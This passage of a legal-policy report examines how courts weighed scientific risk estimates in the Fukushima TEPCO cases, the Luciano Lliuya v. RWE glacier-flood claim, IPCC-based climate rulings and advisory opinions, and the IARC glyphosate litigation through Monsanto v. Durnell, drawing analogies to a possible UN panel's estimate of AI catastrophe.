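The precaution the court considered also mattered. Kaido (2022), in *The TEPCO Shareholders' Lawsuit*, points out that the 2019 court asked whether the assessment was reliable enough to justify shutting the reactors down, and did not rule on lesser measures. Kaido represented the shareholders, so he had reason to stress the point, but it is a good one, because a forecast too weak to justify closing a power station may still justify fitting watertight doors.

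The yearly chance off Fukushima was about 0.2 per cent, so if the forecast tsunami had been certain to cause losses of 13.3 trillion yen, the expected loss would have been roughly 27 billion yen a year. Kusano's analysis suggests that such losses were far from certain, which makes the figure considerably lower, but even a tenth of that sum each year would have paid for substantial waterproofing.

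The judges also disagreed about waterproofing. Kanno wrote that experts before 2011 did not regard it as a reliable defence against tsunamis, while Asakura pointed to nuclear sites elsewhere in Japan where operators had already installed it. The state and the executives also had different legal duties. A regulator's failure to act is unlawful in Japan only if it is extremely unreasonable, whereas company directors owe their company ordinary care. These differences would have remained even if every judge had accepted the 20 per cent probability.

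Whether the Fukushima disaster was foreseeable depended on how a judge described the danger. Nobody had predicted the exact tsunami that came in 2011, but TEPCO's own affiliate had predicted one high enough to flood the site. The 2025 rulings described the danger as the exact tsunami, which made the disaster unforeseeable. Describing it as any tsunami high enough to flood the site is closer to the usual legal test, under which only the kind of harm must be foreseeable. But this broader description is vulnerable to hindsight bias, because once people know about a disaster, almost any earlier warning can look like a forecast of it.

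### One per cent in Huaraz

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in Huaraz, a Peruvian city below Lake Palcacocha. The lake has grown as the glacier above it has melted, and a flood from it devastated the city in 1941. In 2015 he sued RWE, a German energy company, for 0.47 per cent of the cost of protecting his property, the share of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions that his lawyers attributed to RWE.

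Section 1004 of the German Civil Code allowed Luciano Lliuya to sue before any flood occurred. Under it, an owner can demand that whoever is responsible for an actual or seriously threatened interference with the property stop it. Luciano Lliuya had to prove a concrete danger to his own house, not just a general danger to the city.

A court-appointed expert estimated that floodwater had about a 1 per cent chance of reaching Luciano Lliuya's house within 30 years. He said the water would then be only a few centimetres deep and too slow to threaten the building's structure. The Hamm court accepted his evidence and dismissed the claim on 28 May 2025. Luciano Lliuya's side objected that the expert had given too little weight to rock that could fall into the lake as the frozen ground above it thaws. If they were right, the future danger would be greater than past events suggest.

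One per cent in 30 years is about 0.03 per cent a year, or 1 in 3,000. That is roughly a sixth of the committee's figure for the sea off Fukushima and less than a twentieth of its figure for the whole trench. By contrast, the "1 per cent flood" that planners often use when designing flood defences has a 1 per cent chance in *each* year, or about 26 per cent in 30 years. A lawyer who leaves out the period can make a danger seem about thirty times larger or smaller than it is.

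The judges dismissed the claim both because a flood was unlikely and because it would do little damage. The ruling therefore does not set a general threshold of 1 per cent, and nobody knows how they would have treated a 1 per cent chance of a wave that swept the house away. A court that weighs severity as well as probability might uphold a claim at a much lower probability if the danger could kill thousands.

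Luciano Lliuya lost on the facts but won on several points of law. The court held that a large emitter can in principle be responsible for a threat to property on the other side of the world. The emitter could be required to prevent the harm, and if it firmly refused, the property owner could ask a court to make it pay its share of the cost before the damage happened. RWE could not defend itself merely by saying that German authorities had permitted its power stations or that many others had also emitted greenhouse gases. Another claimant who faced a higher probability of damage could use the same reasoning.

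### What made a number count

The committee's official status helped the shareholders at first. Asakura stressed that the state had created the Headquarters to evaluate earthquakes, that the assessment had gone through three stages of discussion, and that many of the country's leading researchers had taken part. He concluded that nobody could dismiss it as a prediction in one researcher's paper. Kino also thought the assessment deserved respect, but he did not think an official forecast created a duty to build by itself.

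How much the experts seemed to agree depended partly on which experts the judge counted. TEPCO's executives relied on the engineering society's 2002 guidance, which assumed no source of large tsunamis off Fukushima, and on seismologists who thought the northern and southern parts of the trench behaved differently. Asakura found that the society had never properly considered a source there, and he treated the seismologists' view as conjecture. According to Kaido, all the scientists who testified at the criminal trial defended the assessment's conclusion, including the chairman of the committee that drafted it. The criminal judges still had doubts. In Hamm, the judges relied on an expert they had chosen themselves, so one scientist's figure decided the question.

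The C grade for reliability could protect the committee but also weaken its warning. It made the committee's limits clear, so an accusation of overstating the danger would have been weak. But people who had ignored the warning could cite the same grade to argue that they had been entitled to wait for more research. In 2022 the Supreme Court's majority described the 20 per cent probability without mentioning the grade, because its decision on causation did not depend on it. If an AI panel labelled a catastrophe probability "low confidence", companies would probably quote the label more often than the number.

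In both countries, it mattered how specific the risk estimate was to a place. The 20 per cent probability applied to 800 km of trench, so no court could tell from it whether a particular reactor was in danger. TEPCO's affiliate used the forecast to calculate the depth of water beside a named building, and this calculation did the executives more harm than the public document did. In Hamm, the claim failed once the expert assessed the risk to a single house instead of the city. A probability of global catastrophe would be even less specific than the trench figure, until a company's own staff worked out what it implied for their model.

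The Sendai High Court's reasoning would give little protection to a company that decided it was safer never to estimate the tsunami. The court held that the minister could have foreseen the danger by having someone make that estimate in 2002, six years before TEPCO's affiliate did so. The Supreme Court overturned the judgment on causation and did not decide whether the danger was foreseeable.

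## IPCC findings in climate cases and advisory opinions

Judges in the major climate cases had firmer evidence than the judges in Japan and Germany, who had to decide for themselves how far to trust one committee's forecast or one expert's estimate. Governments had already agreed on much of the climate science through the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), an assessment panel that the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Dutch courts have used its findings to help set a national emissions target, and international judges have used them to help work out what states owe one another.

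### How governments approve a finding

The IPCC has 195 member countries. Every five to seven years its experts review thousands of scientific papers and write reports on the physical science, the impacts of climate change and ways to limit it. Experts and governments comment extensively before the panel accepts or adopts a report. Each report includes a Summary for Policymakers, which representatives of the member countries go through line by line at a plenary session. The International Court of Justice described this procedure before relying on the panel's work in its *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (United Nations, 2025).

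IPCC experts either state a finding as fact or attach a level of confidence to it. The level shows how well supported the finding is, as the grades from A to D did for Japan's earthquake forecasts. For many findings, the experts also indicate probability with standard terms such as "likely" or "very likely".

A government whose delegates approved a sentence word by word will struggle to call it alarmist in court. It can still argue that newer research has superseded the finding. It can also more easily dispute a passage in one of the chapters, because the line-by-line review covers only the summary.

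Lawyers and judges have noticed how useful the IPCC's procedure is. The Commission of Small Island States (2024), which Antigua and Barbuda and Tuvalu founded to seek advisory opinions, began the science section of its written statement to the Court with this procedure, before discussing the causes of climate change. According to Judge Tomas Heidar, the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea likewise explained the panel's confidence levels and how member countries review and endorse its reports.

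Delegates who can object to a sentence can also weaken it, so the approved text probably leans towards what reluctant governments will accept. That makes it harder to argue that the text exaggerates. The UN's AI panel also needed wording its members could accept, but those members were experts, not governments. A claimant could show that governments had received the panel's report, which is weaker than showing that they had approved its wording.

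### A range that became a duty

Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, sued the Netherlands on behalf of 886 citizens to make it cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. European Union law required the country to cut emissions to 20 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. The lower courts ordered a cut of at least 25 per cent, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on 20 December 2019, according to IISD's *Netherlands Must Prevent Dangerous Climate Change, Dutch Top Court Rules*.

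The judges based the extra five percentage points on the IPCC's fourth assessment report. According to ESCR-Net's *The State of the Netherlands v. Stichting Urgenda*, they followed its finding that industrialised countries had to cut emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by the end of 2020 to keep warming below 2°C.

That finding gives the emissions cut that would meet a temperature goal, but scientists cannot decide whether a country must pursue the goal. Governments had largely decided that themselves. In 2010 the parties to the UN climate convention, including the Netherlands, recorded that "deep cuts in global greenhouse gas emissions are required according to science". They cited the same IPCC report and gave 2°C as the limit. The Supreme Court relied on decisions of this kind and on European and Dutch policies that had supported larger cuts, as ESCR-Net notes. The court based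 the legal duty on the state's obligation to protect the lives and well-being of its residents.

The range also applied to industrialised countries as a group, so in principle one country could do less if others did more. The courts therefore ordered only the bottom of the range. To defend 20 per cent, the state would have had to explain why an industrialised country should do less than the smallest cut the scientists had given for the group. The state also argued about the limits of a judge's role. The summary at the head of the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) judgment lists among the issues whether the order was an impermissible command to legislate and where the political domain begins.

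The government met the target by the end of 2020. Emissions exceeded that level again in later years, partly because they rose after the Covid-19 lockdowns, according to International IDEA's *Urgenda Foundation v State of the Netherlands*.

Scientists often publish a range to show how uncertain they are, and in *Urgenda* the Dutch courts made the lower end of one a legal minimum. If an AI panel put the chance of catastrophe at "1 to 10 per cent", lawyers might treat 1 per cent the same way. But the *Urgenda* range described how much to cut emissions, so a judge could write it into an order almost unchanged. With a probability of catastrophe, a court would still need to decide what level of risk is acceptable and which measures would achieve it, and it could not take either answer from the panel's number. A court would face a similar problem in applying a range for a group of countries to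 a single company, because the range gives no percentage for any company.

### "Best available science"

In December 2022, the Commission of Small Island States asked the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) what the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires of states on climate change. On 21 May 2024, the judges held unanimously that greenhouse gas emissions are marine pollution and that states must take all necessary measures to prevent, reduce and control it. According to ITLOS's *Tribunal Delivers Unanimous Advisory Opinion in Case No. 31* (2024), states should determine those measures objectively, "taking into account, inter alia, the best available science", as well as international rules and the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C.

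The Tribunal also said that this science is "found in the works of the IPCC which reflect the scientific consensus", in the words Heidar quotes. For example, it relied on a 2019 IPCC report for its account of how warming damages the ocean, as Columbia Law School's *Why Climate Science Matters for International Law* describes. But EJIL: Talk!'s *Stringent due diligence duties of cooperation and assistance to climate vulnerable states* points out that the Tribunal also said science alone should not determine what measures are necessary, because other factors count too. The Dutch courts had likewise considered both the science and what governments had agreed.

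The opinion also covers states' duty under the Convention to try to measure and analyse the risks of marine pollution from emissions, and to publish the results or send them to an international organisation. A government that says nothing about a danger because it fears liability could therefore breach the law.

The International Court of Justice gave its advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The UN General Assembly had requested it in a resolution that 132 states sponsored. The Court said it would rely primarily on IPCC reports, which the participants agreed "constitute the best available science on the causes, nature and consequences of climate change". It added that anyone deciding what counts as significant harm to the climate has to consider this science, and that for now the place to look for it is "the reports of the IPCC".

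The judges could say this easily because nobody in the proceedings offered a competing body of science. Japan's earthquake committee did face competing science, and an AI panel probably would too, because experts disagree widely about loss of control.

In November 2024 the Court's judges took the unusual step of meeting privately with Jim Skea, the IPCC's chair, and eight other climate scientists, as Carbon Brief's *ICJ* reports. The Court said the aim was to "enhance the court's understanding" of the panel's key findings. Critics of the climate chapter in the American judges' manual could object here too, because nobody can cross-examine a scientist in a private meeting. The objection is weaker when all sides accept the scientists' reports, but it would be serious if judges met privately with scientists whose estimate was disputed.

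Human rights courts have also taken up climate change. The International Court of Justice cited the European Court of Human Rights' April 2024 judgment in *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* among rulings that connect human rights with environmental protection.

### From a report to due diligence

In 1949, in a dispute between the United Kingdom and Albania, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not "allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. The word "knowingly" gives scientific reports much of their legal importance. In 2025 the Court drew on that ruling, among others, to explain a state's duty to prevent environmental harm.

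The duty begins when there is a risk of significant harm. To decide whether an activity creates that risk, the International Court considers the probability and severity of the harm together, as the Hamm court had in Luciano Lliuya's case. The International Court gave no formula for combining them.

A state with such a risk on its territory must act with due diligence. It must use the means reasonably available to it, including laws, inspections and enforcement, but it does not have to succeed in preventing the harm. The more probable and serious the harm, the more the state must do. Scientific reports can supply evidence of both probability and seriousness. The United Nations text describes the IPCC's reports as "comprehensive and authoritative restatements of the best available science" at the time of their publication. New knowledge can make the duty more demanding in the five to seven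 years before the next assessment.

Due diligence requires a state to actively seek the scientific information it needs. A state therefore cannot protect itself by not reading IPCC reports, and a claimant does not have to prove that a particular minister read them. The Sendai High Court had reasoned similarly about Japan's economy minister. The International Court of Justice made an exception for states that lack the resources to obtain scientific information or act on it.

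How much a state must do depends partly on how good the evidence is. If scientists generally recognise that significant harm is highly probable, the standard becomes stricter for every state. Reliable evidence of a risk is enough to require appropriate measures. Even when the evidence is weaker, a state breaches due diligence if it ignores "plausible indications of potential risks", a phrase the Court took from a 2011 opinion of the Law of the Sea Tribunal. The Court also cited the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which governments may not use a lack of full certainty about serious or irreversible damage to postpone cost-effective precautions.

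TEPCO's managers responded to a warning only by asking for more research. A state that did the same after a plausible warning of serious environmental harm would have a weaker excuse under international law than the managers had in the Japanese courts. It is unsettled whether these rules extend to harm from AI, because the Court was interpreting a duty to protect the environment. If they did, a claimant would argue that the UN panel's warning of possible catastrophe was a plausible indication of risk, and that no probability was needed. The strictest version of the duty would be harder to invoke, because scientists do not generally recognise an AI catastrophe as highly probable.

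The Court said a state may also be responsible for failing to regulate the emissions of private companies under its jurisdiction. The wrongful act would be the state's own failure to regulate, so a claimant need not show that the companies acted on the state's behalf. Most frontier AI developers are also private companies.

### When states knew

If a state must act on what it knows or should know, the date of that knowledge matters. The Court's opinion includes a history that lawyers could use to establish that date. In 1979 experts at the First World Climate Conference declared "with some confidence" that human activity had raised carbon dioxide in the atmosphere by about 15 per cent in a century, and said it appeared "plausible" that this would gradually warm the lower atmosphere. In 1985 scientists from 29 countries concluded that greenhouse gases were likely to be the most important cause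 of climate change over the next century.

The IPCC's first report, published in 1990, concluded that human activity was substantially increasing the concentration of greenhouse gases and that industrialised countries should take the lead in responding. Governments included much of this in the UN climate convention in 1992. From then on, claimants could cite the states' own treaty as well as the scientists' findings.

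The Court did not choose among these dates. It said that the period over which a particular state had breached its obligations would have to be decided in an individual case. A small island state might argue for 1979, relying on the word "plausible". A large emitter would prefer a later date, and could reply that judges should not apply the precautionary rule of 1992 to a statement made thirteen years earlier. The cautious sentences written for one conference appeared in an international court's opinion 46 years later, a use that the experts involved are unlikely to have expected.

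### How the Court handled "likely"

The Court repeated the IPCC's calibrated terms without giving the percentages they stand for. It reported, for instance, that human influence was "very likely" the main driver of sea level rise since 1971, and that warming was more likely than not to reach 1.5°C before 2040 even with very low emissions. Readers who do not know the IPCC's scale cannot tell from the opinion how much doubt each term allows.

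The judges omitted some of the IPCC's uncertainty when they wrote in their own voice. They said that hurricanes, droughts and heatwaves "are becoming more frequent and intense" and listed this among the consequences of climate change. Four paragraphs later, they reported the IPCC's finding that human influence had "likely" increased the chance of such events. On the panel's scale, "likely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that the finding is wrong.

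This did little to weaken the Court's conclusions. The finding it needed most was that human activities cause global warming, and the IPCC had said that they do so "unequivocally", so the judges had good reason to call it scientifically established. A claim that depends on several hedged findings would be more vulnerable. If two findings are independent and each has a 66 per cent chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only about 44 per cent. A judge who accepted each as a fact because it was "likely" would reach a conclusion that was probably false.

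In one place, the Court called the duty to pursue domestic emission cuts stringent because the best available science indicated that risks and damage escalate with every increment of warming. The Court quoted this finding with the IPCC's confidence label, "very high confidence", and the label itself helped to raise the legal standard.

The Court mentioned only high and very high confidence levels in its survey of the science. It therefore gave no guidance on how much weight to give a "medium confidence" finding, and an AI panel's estimate of the probability of catastrophe would probably deserve medium confidence at best. A state's lawyer would say that such a finding is not reliable evidence. The other side would answer that it is at least a plausible indication of a risk, which a state is not allowed to ignore.

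The Court made the standard stricter when harm is "highly probable" but, like scientists who use uncalibrated language, did not say how probable that is. A 70 per cent chance is "likely" on the IPCC's scale, but lawyers could dispute whether it is also "highly probable". Governments' decisions contain similar ambiguity. In 2011 the parties to the climate convention expressed concern that their pledges fell short of a path with "a likely chance" of keeping warming below 2°C or 1.5°C. If they meant "likely" in the IPCC's sense, that path could still have a one-in-three chance of failing.

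### Proving who caused the damage

The Court pointed out that lawyers and climate scientists use "attribution" differently. Scientists use it to mean estimating how much each of several causes contributed to an event. In the law of state responsibility, it means treating an act or omission as the conduct of a particular state. A scientific finding that warming made a flood worse therefore does not show that any government broke the law.

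A claimant can establish that a state breached its duty without proving damage, but must prove causation to obtain compensation. The Court requires "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrongful act and the injury, and said this test is flexible enough for climate cases. It rejected some participants' argument that nobody could prove causation for a problem as diffuse as climate change, and others' argument that judges should presume it.

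The Court divided proof of causation into two parts. A claimant must first link a climatic event or trend to human-caused climate change, which is often possible with scientific evidence. The IPCC, for example, has published data linking human influence to increases in heatwaves, flooding and drought. The claimant must then show how far a particular state or group of states caused the resulting damage, which can only be determined case by case.

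Scientists can also help with the second part, because they can calculate each state's total emissions. According to the IPCC, developed countries produced 57 per cent of carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and the least developed countries produced 0.4 per cent. An estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe would include no comparable record of how much each party had contributed to the danger. However, investigators might be able to trace an AI disaster to one system, which is impossible for a rise in sea level.

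Advisory opinions do not bind states, and neither court found that any particular state had broken the law. The International Court said that the consequences of a breach would depend on the breach and the harm it caused. A state that has not suffered harm may sue another to stop a breach, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. Future claimants can cite the opinions as authority on the science and the duty of care, but they must still prove most other parts of their case.

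### Leaving the panel

On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (The White House, 2026), covering 66 bodies. They include the IPCC and the UN climate convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*, which adds that the administration had identified the organisations as "wasteful, ineffective, and harmful". Carbon Brief's *Q&A* notes that for UN entities the memorandum defines withdrawal as ceasing to take part in them or fund them.

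Leaving the IPCC does little to reduce what a state can be said to know. The reports are public, and due diligence requires a state to seek out scientific information even if it did not help produce it. The Court also said that judges should decide objectively whether a risk exists, so a government's disbelief is no defence. The exception for states that lack the resources to follow the science would not help the United States. Withdrawal also cannot undo the country's earlier participation, since it was still a member when the panel completed its latest set of reports in March 2023.

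A government that leaves the IPCC can say that it never approved the wording of later reports. But it loses the chance to object to that wording before publication, and other states may still present it in court as the best available science.

Leaving the climate treaties has a clearer legal consequence than leaving the IPCC. Customary duties bind every state, including those outside the treaties. The Court said that a non-member might meet these duties by cooperating as a member would, but that otherwise it has "the full burden of demonstrating" that its policies comply. That passage concerns the treaties, so leaving only the IPCC would not shift the burden of proof.

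The withdrawal could affect future judges more than the departing state. In 2025 the Court was able to adopt the IPCC's findings partly because the participants agreed on their quality. If a major government disputed the reports in court, the judges would have to explain why they trusted the panel's methods, reviewers and confidence levels. The panel's procedures would probably withstand that examination, but the judges could no longer rely on the participants' agreement to skip it.

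## The IARC glyphosate classification in court and the campaign against it

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), the World Health Organization's cancer agency, leaves its conclusions to independent scientists, whereas governments help to approve the IPCC's wording. In March 2015 a working group of these scientists classified glyphosate, the main ingredient of the weedkiller Roundup, as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Tens of thousands of people with cancer sued Roundup's maker, Monsanto, which the German company Bayer bought in 2018. The classification helped to start the litigation but could not prove anyone's case. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court blocked the main type of claim in the litigation.

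### What "probably carcinogenic" means

IARC's categories show how strong the evidence is that something can cause cancer, not how many cancers it causes. IARC (2018) explained in a briefing note for its governing bodies that tobacco, plutonium and processed meat all belong to Group 1, "carcinogenic to humans", although they are not equally dangerous. By then it had evaluated 1,003 agents and put 120 in Group 1, 380 in Groups 2A and 2B ("probably" and "possibly" carcinogenic), 502 in Group 3 ("not classifiable") and only one in Group 4 ("probably not carcinogenic"). IARC says it selects agents that are already under some suspicion, in response to critics who joke that it thinks everything causes cancer.

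The glyphosate group met in Lyon for eight days and graded the published studies. It found "limited" evidence in humans, meaning that exposed people had more cancer and glyphosate was a credible cause, but the group could not confidently rule out chance, bias or other factors. It found "sufficient" evidence in laboratory animals. Under IARC's rules, those two grades automatically put a substance in Group 2A, as a federal judge explained in a 2018 ruling published by the Caselaw Access Project.

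Unlike the IPCC, which attaches a number to "likely", IARC attaches none to "probably", so Group 2A does not mean that glyphosate is more likely than not to cause cancer. The classification also identifies only a hazard, so a substance can be in Group 2A even if the risk at ordinary exposures is very low.

### Why the American regulator disagreed

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had already reached the opposite conclusion in 1991. After Monsanto submitted new evidence, the agency moved glyphosate to a category for substances with "evidence of non-carcinogenicity in humans", according to an appeals court opinion that Monsanto (2021) reprinted in a petition to the Supreme Court. The EPA reviewed glyphosate again after IARC's classification and did not change its conclusion.

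Regulators often attribute the disagreement to the difference between hazard and risk. In FoodNavigator's *EFSA defends its stance on glyphosate as the war of words continues* (2016), the head of the European Food Safety Authority says that IARC's classifications are for screening, which is why red meat can share a category with a pesticide. A regulator also considers how much people absorb.

This explains only part of the disagreement, because the EPA also considered whether glyphosate can cause cancer at all, and thought it unlikely. The two agencies had read different studies, as IARC considers only publicly available research, whereas the EPA also uses unpublished studies that manufacturers submit. In a court brief, the Environmental Working Group (2025), an advocacy organisation, cited a 2019 comparison by Charles Benbrook, who has worked as an expert for people suing Monsanto. Benbrook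 found that, in assessing whether glyphosate damages genes, the EPA had relied mostly on company-commissioned tests, nearly all of them negative, and IARC mostly on published papers, about 70 per cent of them positive. The EPA had also concentrated on pure glyphosate and the general public, while IARC gave more weight to finished products and to people who spray them at work.

Neither selection of studies is obviously better. Unpublished industry studies often follow strict testing protocols, but outsiders cannot check them, and journals are more likely to publish a positive result than a negative one. In 2022 a federal appeals court set aside the EPA's 2020 conclusions on human health, finding that the agency had not adequately supported its view on cancer. The EPA is now re-evaluating glyphosate.

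### From a hazard to a cause

By July 2018, more than 400 federal lawsuits were before one judge, Vince Chhabria in San Francisco. He first had to decide whether a jury could reasonably find that glyphosate causes non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer, at exposures people might realistically experience. His example was a professional gardener who sprays Roundup without protection for many hours a day over decades. If the claimants had no reliable expert on that question, all their cases would end.

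Chhabria disagreed with the claimants' lawyers, who had assumed it was enough to show that IARC's classification was scientifically sound. A civil jury must decide whether a claim is more likely true than not, but IARC had asked only whether glyphosate could cause cancer "under some circumstances" and had given "probably" no quantitative meaning. He wrote that a substance could warrant precautions and further study without being dangerous enough to support a verdict. He also complained that some of the claimants' experts largely "parrot" IARC's analysis.

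The claimants' case survived because three of their experts had themselves weighed the human studies and concluded that glyphosate causes lymphoma at realistic exposures. Judge Chhabria thought the human evidence "rather weak" and called the question very close. But the appeals court above him reads *Daubert*, the Supreme Court's test for expert evidence, as favouring admission, so he left shaky opinions for the jury to judge.

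Later experts did not automatically get the same treatment. After a hearing in April 2024, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California excluded an expert, Luoping Zhang, whose opinion rested on a pooled analysis of earlier studies, and ruled for Monsanto without a trial (*Pretrial Order No. 293*).

### Three verdicts

California juries heard the first three cases and awarded enormous sums, which judges then cut.

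| Case | Jury's award | Final or reduced award |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson (2018) | $289 million | $20.5 million |
| Hardeman (2019) | $80 million | $25.3 million |
| Pilliod (2019) | $2.055 billion | $86.7 million |

Dewayne Johnson sprayed Roundup as a school groundskeeper. The trial judge cut his award to $78.5 million, and an appeals court cut it again. Alva and Alberta Pilliod, a married couple, both had non-Hodgkin lymphoma. Edwin Hardeman, whose case was the first to go to federal trial, had used Roundup on his land in Sonoma County.

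Most of the money was punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct. Hardeman's jury awarded $75 million in punitive damages on top of about $5.3 million for his losses. Chhabria reduced the punitive damages to $20 million, the figure in the itemised final judgment reported in HarrisMartin's *Roundup MDL Judge Enters Judgment After 9th Circuit Affirms $25 Million Verdict*. IARC's classification did not cover Monsanto's conduct. The jurors were reacting largely to evidence of that conduct, much of it in the company's own e-mails.

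Hardeman's case also limits how much a later classification can help a claimant. He stopped using Roundup in 2012, so nothing IARC published in 2015 could have put Monsanto on notice while he was spraying. His lawyers had to show that Monsanto could have known of the danger from earlier studies. The appeals court approved Chhabria's decision to let the jury hear about IARC's classification and three regulators' rejections of it, but not about other regulators.

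Monsanto won many later trials, but the number of claims made settlement attractive. Courthouse News' *Roundup settlement of up to $45 million wins final approval* reports that Bayer settled almost 100,000 of the suits in June 2020 for $10.9 billion. The smaller settlement, of up to $45 million, went to shoppers who said they had overpaid for bottles without a cancer warning. Shoppers did not need to have cancer to claim, and they submitted more than 226,000 valid claims.

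### California's compulsory warning

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list of carcinogens. The state must list substances that IARC identifies, on certain grounds, as causing cancer, so it added glyphosate in 2017 without assessing the risk itself. The classification thus had a direct legal effect that the scientists who made it had not considered and could not adjust.

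Farm groups and Monsanto sued California, arguing that the state was forcing them to say something misleading. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses from most compelled speech, but a state can more easily require a warning that is purely factual and uncontroversial. In November 2023 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that California could not require the glyphosate warning. The majority thought the standard text, which said glyphosate was known to cause cancer, would mislead ordinary readers because most regulators disagreed.

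California had also offered a longer warning saying that IARC had classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic while the EPA had found it unlikely to cause cancer. Both statements were true, but the majority rejected the warning because as a whole it favoured one side of an ongoing scientific dispute. The dissenting judge thought a warning that accurately reported both positions might be acceptable. A government that wanted companies to print an AI panel's catastrophe estimate on their products would face the same objection, and accurately attributing the number to the panel might not overcome it.

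### *Monsanto v. Durnell*

John Durnell of Missouri used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma. He sued Monsanto in 2019, claiming that it should have put a cancer warning on the label. After a nine-day trial, a jury awarded him $1.25 million for failure to warn. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned that award by seven votes to two in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* on 25 June 2026.

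The case was about preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law. FIFRA, the federal pesticide statute, forbids states from imposing labelling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. Both sides accepted that a state-law duty to warn, enforced by a jury, counts as a state requirement, but they disagreed about what federal law required of Monsanto.

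Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, based the decision on the label. Before the EPA registers a pesticide, it must determine that the label contains every warning necessary to protect health and nothing false or misleading. The manufacturer must then use that label and cannot add a health warning without the agency's approval. The EPA had repeatedly approved Roundup's label without a cancer warning. The Missouri verdict imposed a warning requirement that federal law did not, so FIFRA blocked it.

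Kavanaugh relied on *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), in which the Court held that federal approval of a medical device creates requirements that state juries cannot alter. Durnell's lawyers relied on *Bates v. Dow Agrosciences* (2005), in which farmers sued over a pesticide that damaged their crops and the Court let states enforce labelling duties that match FIFRA's. Kavanaugh said *Bates* was different because the farmers had complained about how well the product worked, which the EPA had not reviewed, but the agency does review safety.

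Durnell also argued that scientific evidence can change faster than a label does. Kavanaugh replied that manufacturers must report new evidence of harm, the EPA must review each registration every 15 years, and anyone can petition the agency and then go to court. He cited the reports that the EPA commissioned on glyphosate after IARC's classification as an example of the system working. IARC's hazard finding thus helped the company, because the EPA's response to it became evidence that the regulator was paying attention.

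Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson dissented, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch. She argued that the federal requirement is FIFRA's ban on "misbranded" pesticides, which include any that lack a necessary and adequate health warning. In her view, Missouri law added nothing to this because it imposes the same requirement. Under FIFRA, registration is also never a defence to an offence under the statute and is only prima facie (rebuttable) evidence of compliance. She reasoned that if the EPA's approval can be wrong, it cannot conclusively settle what the law requires.

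Her best example was a Roundup label that the EPA approved in 1999, which did not warn that the product could leak onto the user. The agency later decided that the label was inadequate and fined Monsanto for selling a misbranded pesticide. She also listed six times the EPA had let manufacturers add state-specific cancer warnings without prior approval, including one involving a Bayer subsidiary.

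The leak case is hard to reconcile with the majority's account, in which the EPA is unlikely to act against a company for using its approved label. Kavanaugh relied on the government's statement in court that the agency does not bring such cases, and said that the registration provision applied only to federal enforcement. He could be right about the provision even if the government's statement was too broad, because an agency's power to correct its own mistake does not necessarily extend to juries in 50 states.

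The justices did not decide whether glyphosate causes cancer. Their opinion rests on the statute. Mother Jones' *It just got harder to sue over glyphosate* (2026) reports that the ruling was based on a 2013 study that Monsanto had ghostwritten, but the opinion cites no such study. An international panel's finding may therefore carry little legal weight if Congress has given a national regulator final authority and that regulator disagrees. No American agency approves warnings for AI models in this way. If Congress created such a system with a similar clause, developers could use the agency's approval against a claimant who relied on a UN panel.

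### The remaining claims and the settlement

In the commentary *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), Ebner welcomes the ruling and writes that it effectively ends every unresolved failure-to-warn suit over Roundup. In *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), the law firm Wiley describes a narrower holding, which bars a claim that a label lacked a health warning if the EPA had assessed the data and determined that the warning was not required. On that reading, a claim about a danger the agency never assessed might still be open.

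FIFRA's preemption clause covers only labelling and packaging. Under *Bates*, people can still sue over a product's design or manufacture, negligent testing, or a broken express promise. A state can also ban a pesticide. Claimants must still prove that glyphosate caused the illness, and a design claim may be harder to win because it requires showing more than a missing warning on the label.

Bayer has agreed to a nationwide settlement worth up to $7.25 billion. Judge Timothy Boyer of Missouri gave it final approval on 20 November 2026, according to WGCU's *Bayer reaches Roundup settlement that could cost the company billions* (2026). Claimants could receive between $10,000 and $165,000, depending on exposure, age and illness. Iowa Public Radio's *A judge approves Bayer's $7 billion nationwide Roundup settlement* (2026) says Bayer will pay over two decades. Bill Billings, an Iowan with lymphoma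 who had sprayed his yard almost daily in the growing season, told the station he did not consider the settlement a win.

The plan also covers people who are not yet ill. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Judge approves $7.25 billion Roundup settlement*, they must have been exposed before 17 February 2026 and be diagnosed within 16 years of when the agreement takes effect. The approval is open to appeal, and Bayer says an appeal would suspend further payments. The company admits no wrongdoing and maintains that glyphosate is safe when people follow the label.

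### The campaign against the agency

IARC was not a defendant in any of these cases, but the litigation gave Monsanto's lawyers a reason and a means to investigate its scientists. They could use subpoenas to question Americans who had served on the working group. Le Monde reported that members in other countries all received the same letter from Monsanto's law firm, demanding the files from their work on glyphosate.

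In March 2017 the lawyers questioned Aaron Blair, the epidemiologist who had chaired the group. Blair was also a lead investigator on the Agricultural Health Study, which follows pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina, and the lawyers obtained unpublished manuscripts from it. Reuters suggested in a June article that Blair had known of data that would have changed the result. In October it published a second article, based on a draft of IARC's report that the journalist had obtained from Monsanto. Reuters approached 16 members of the group about the drafts, and IARC (2017) reminded all parties not to pressure or intimidate scientists over their role.

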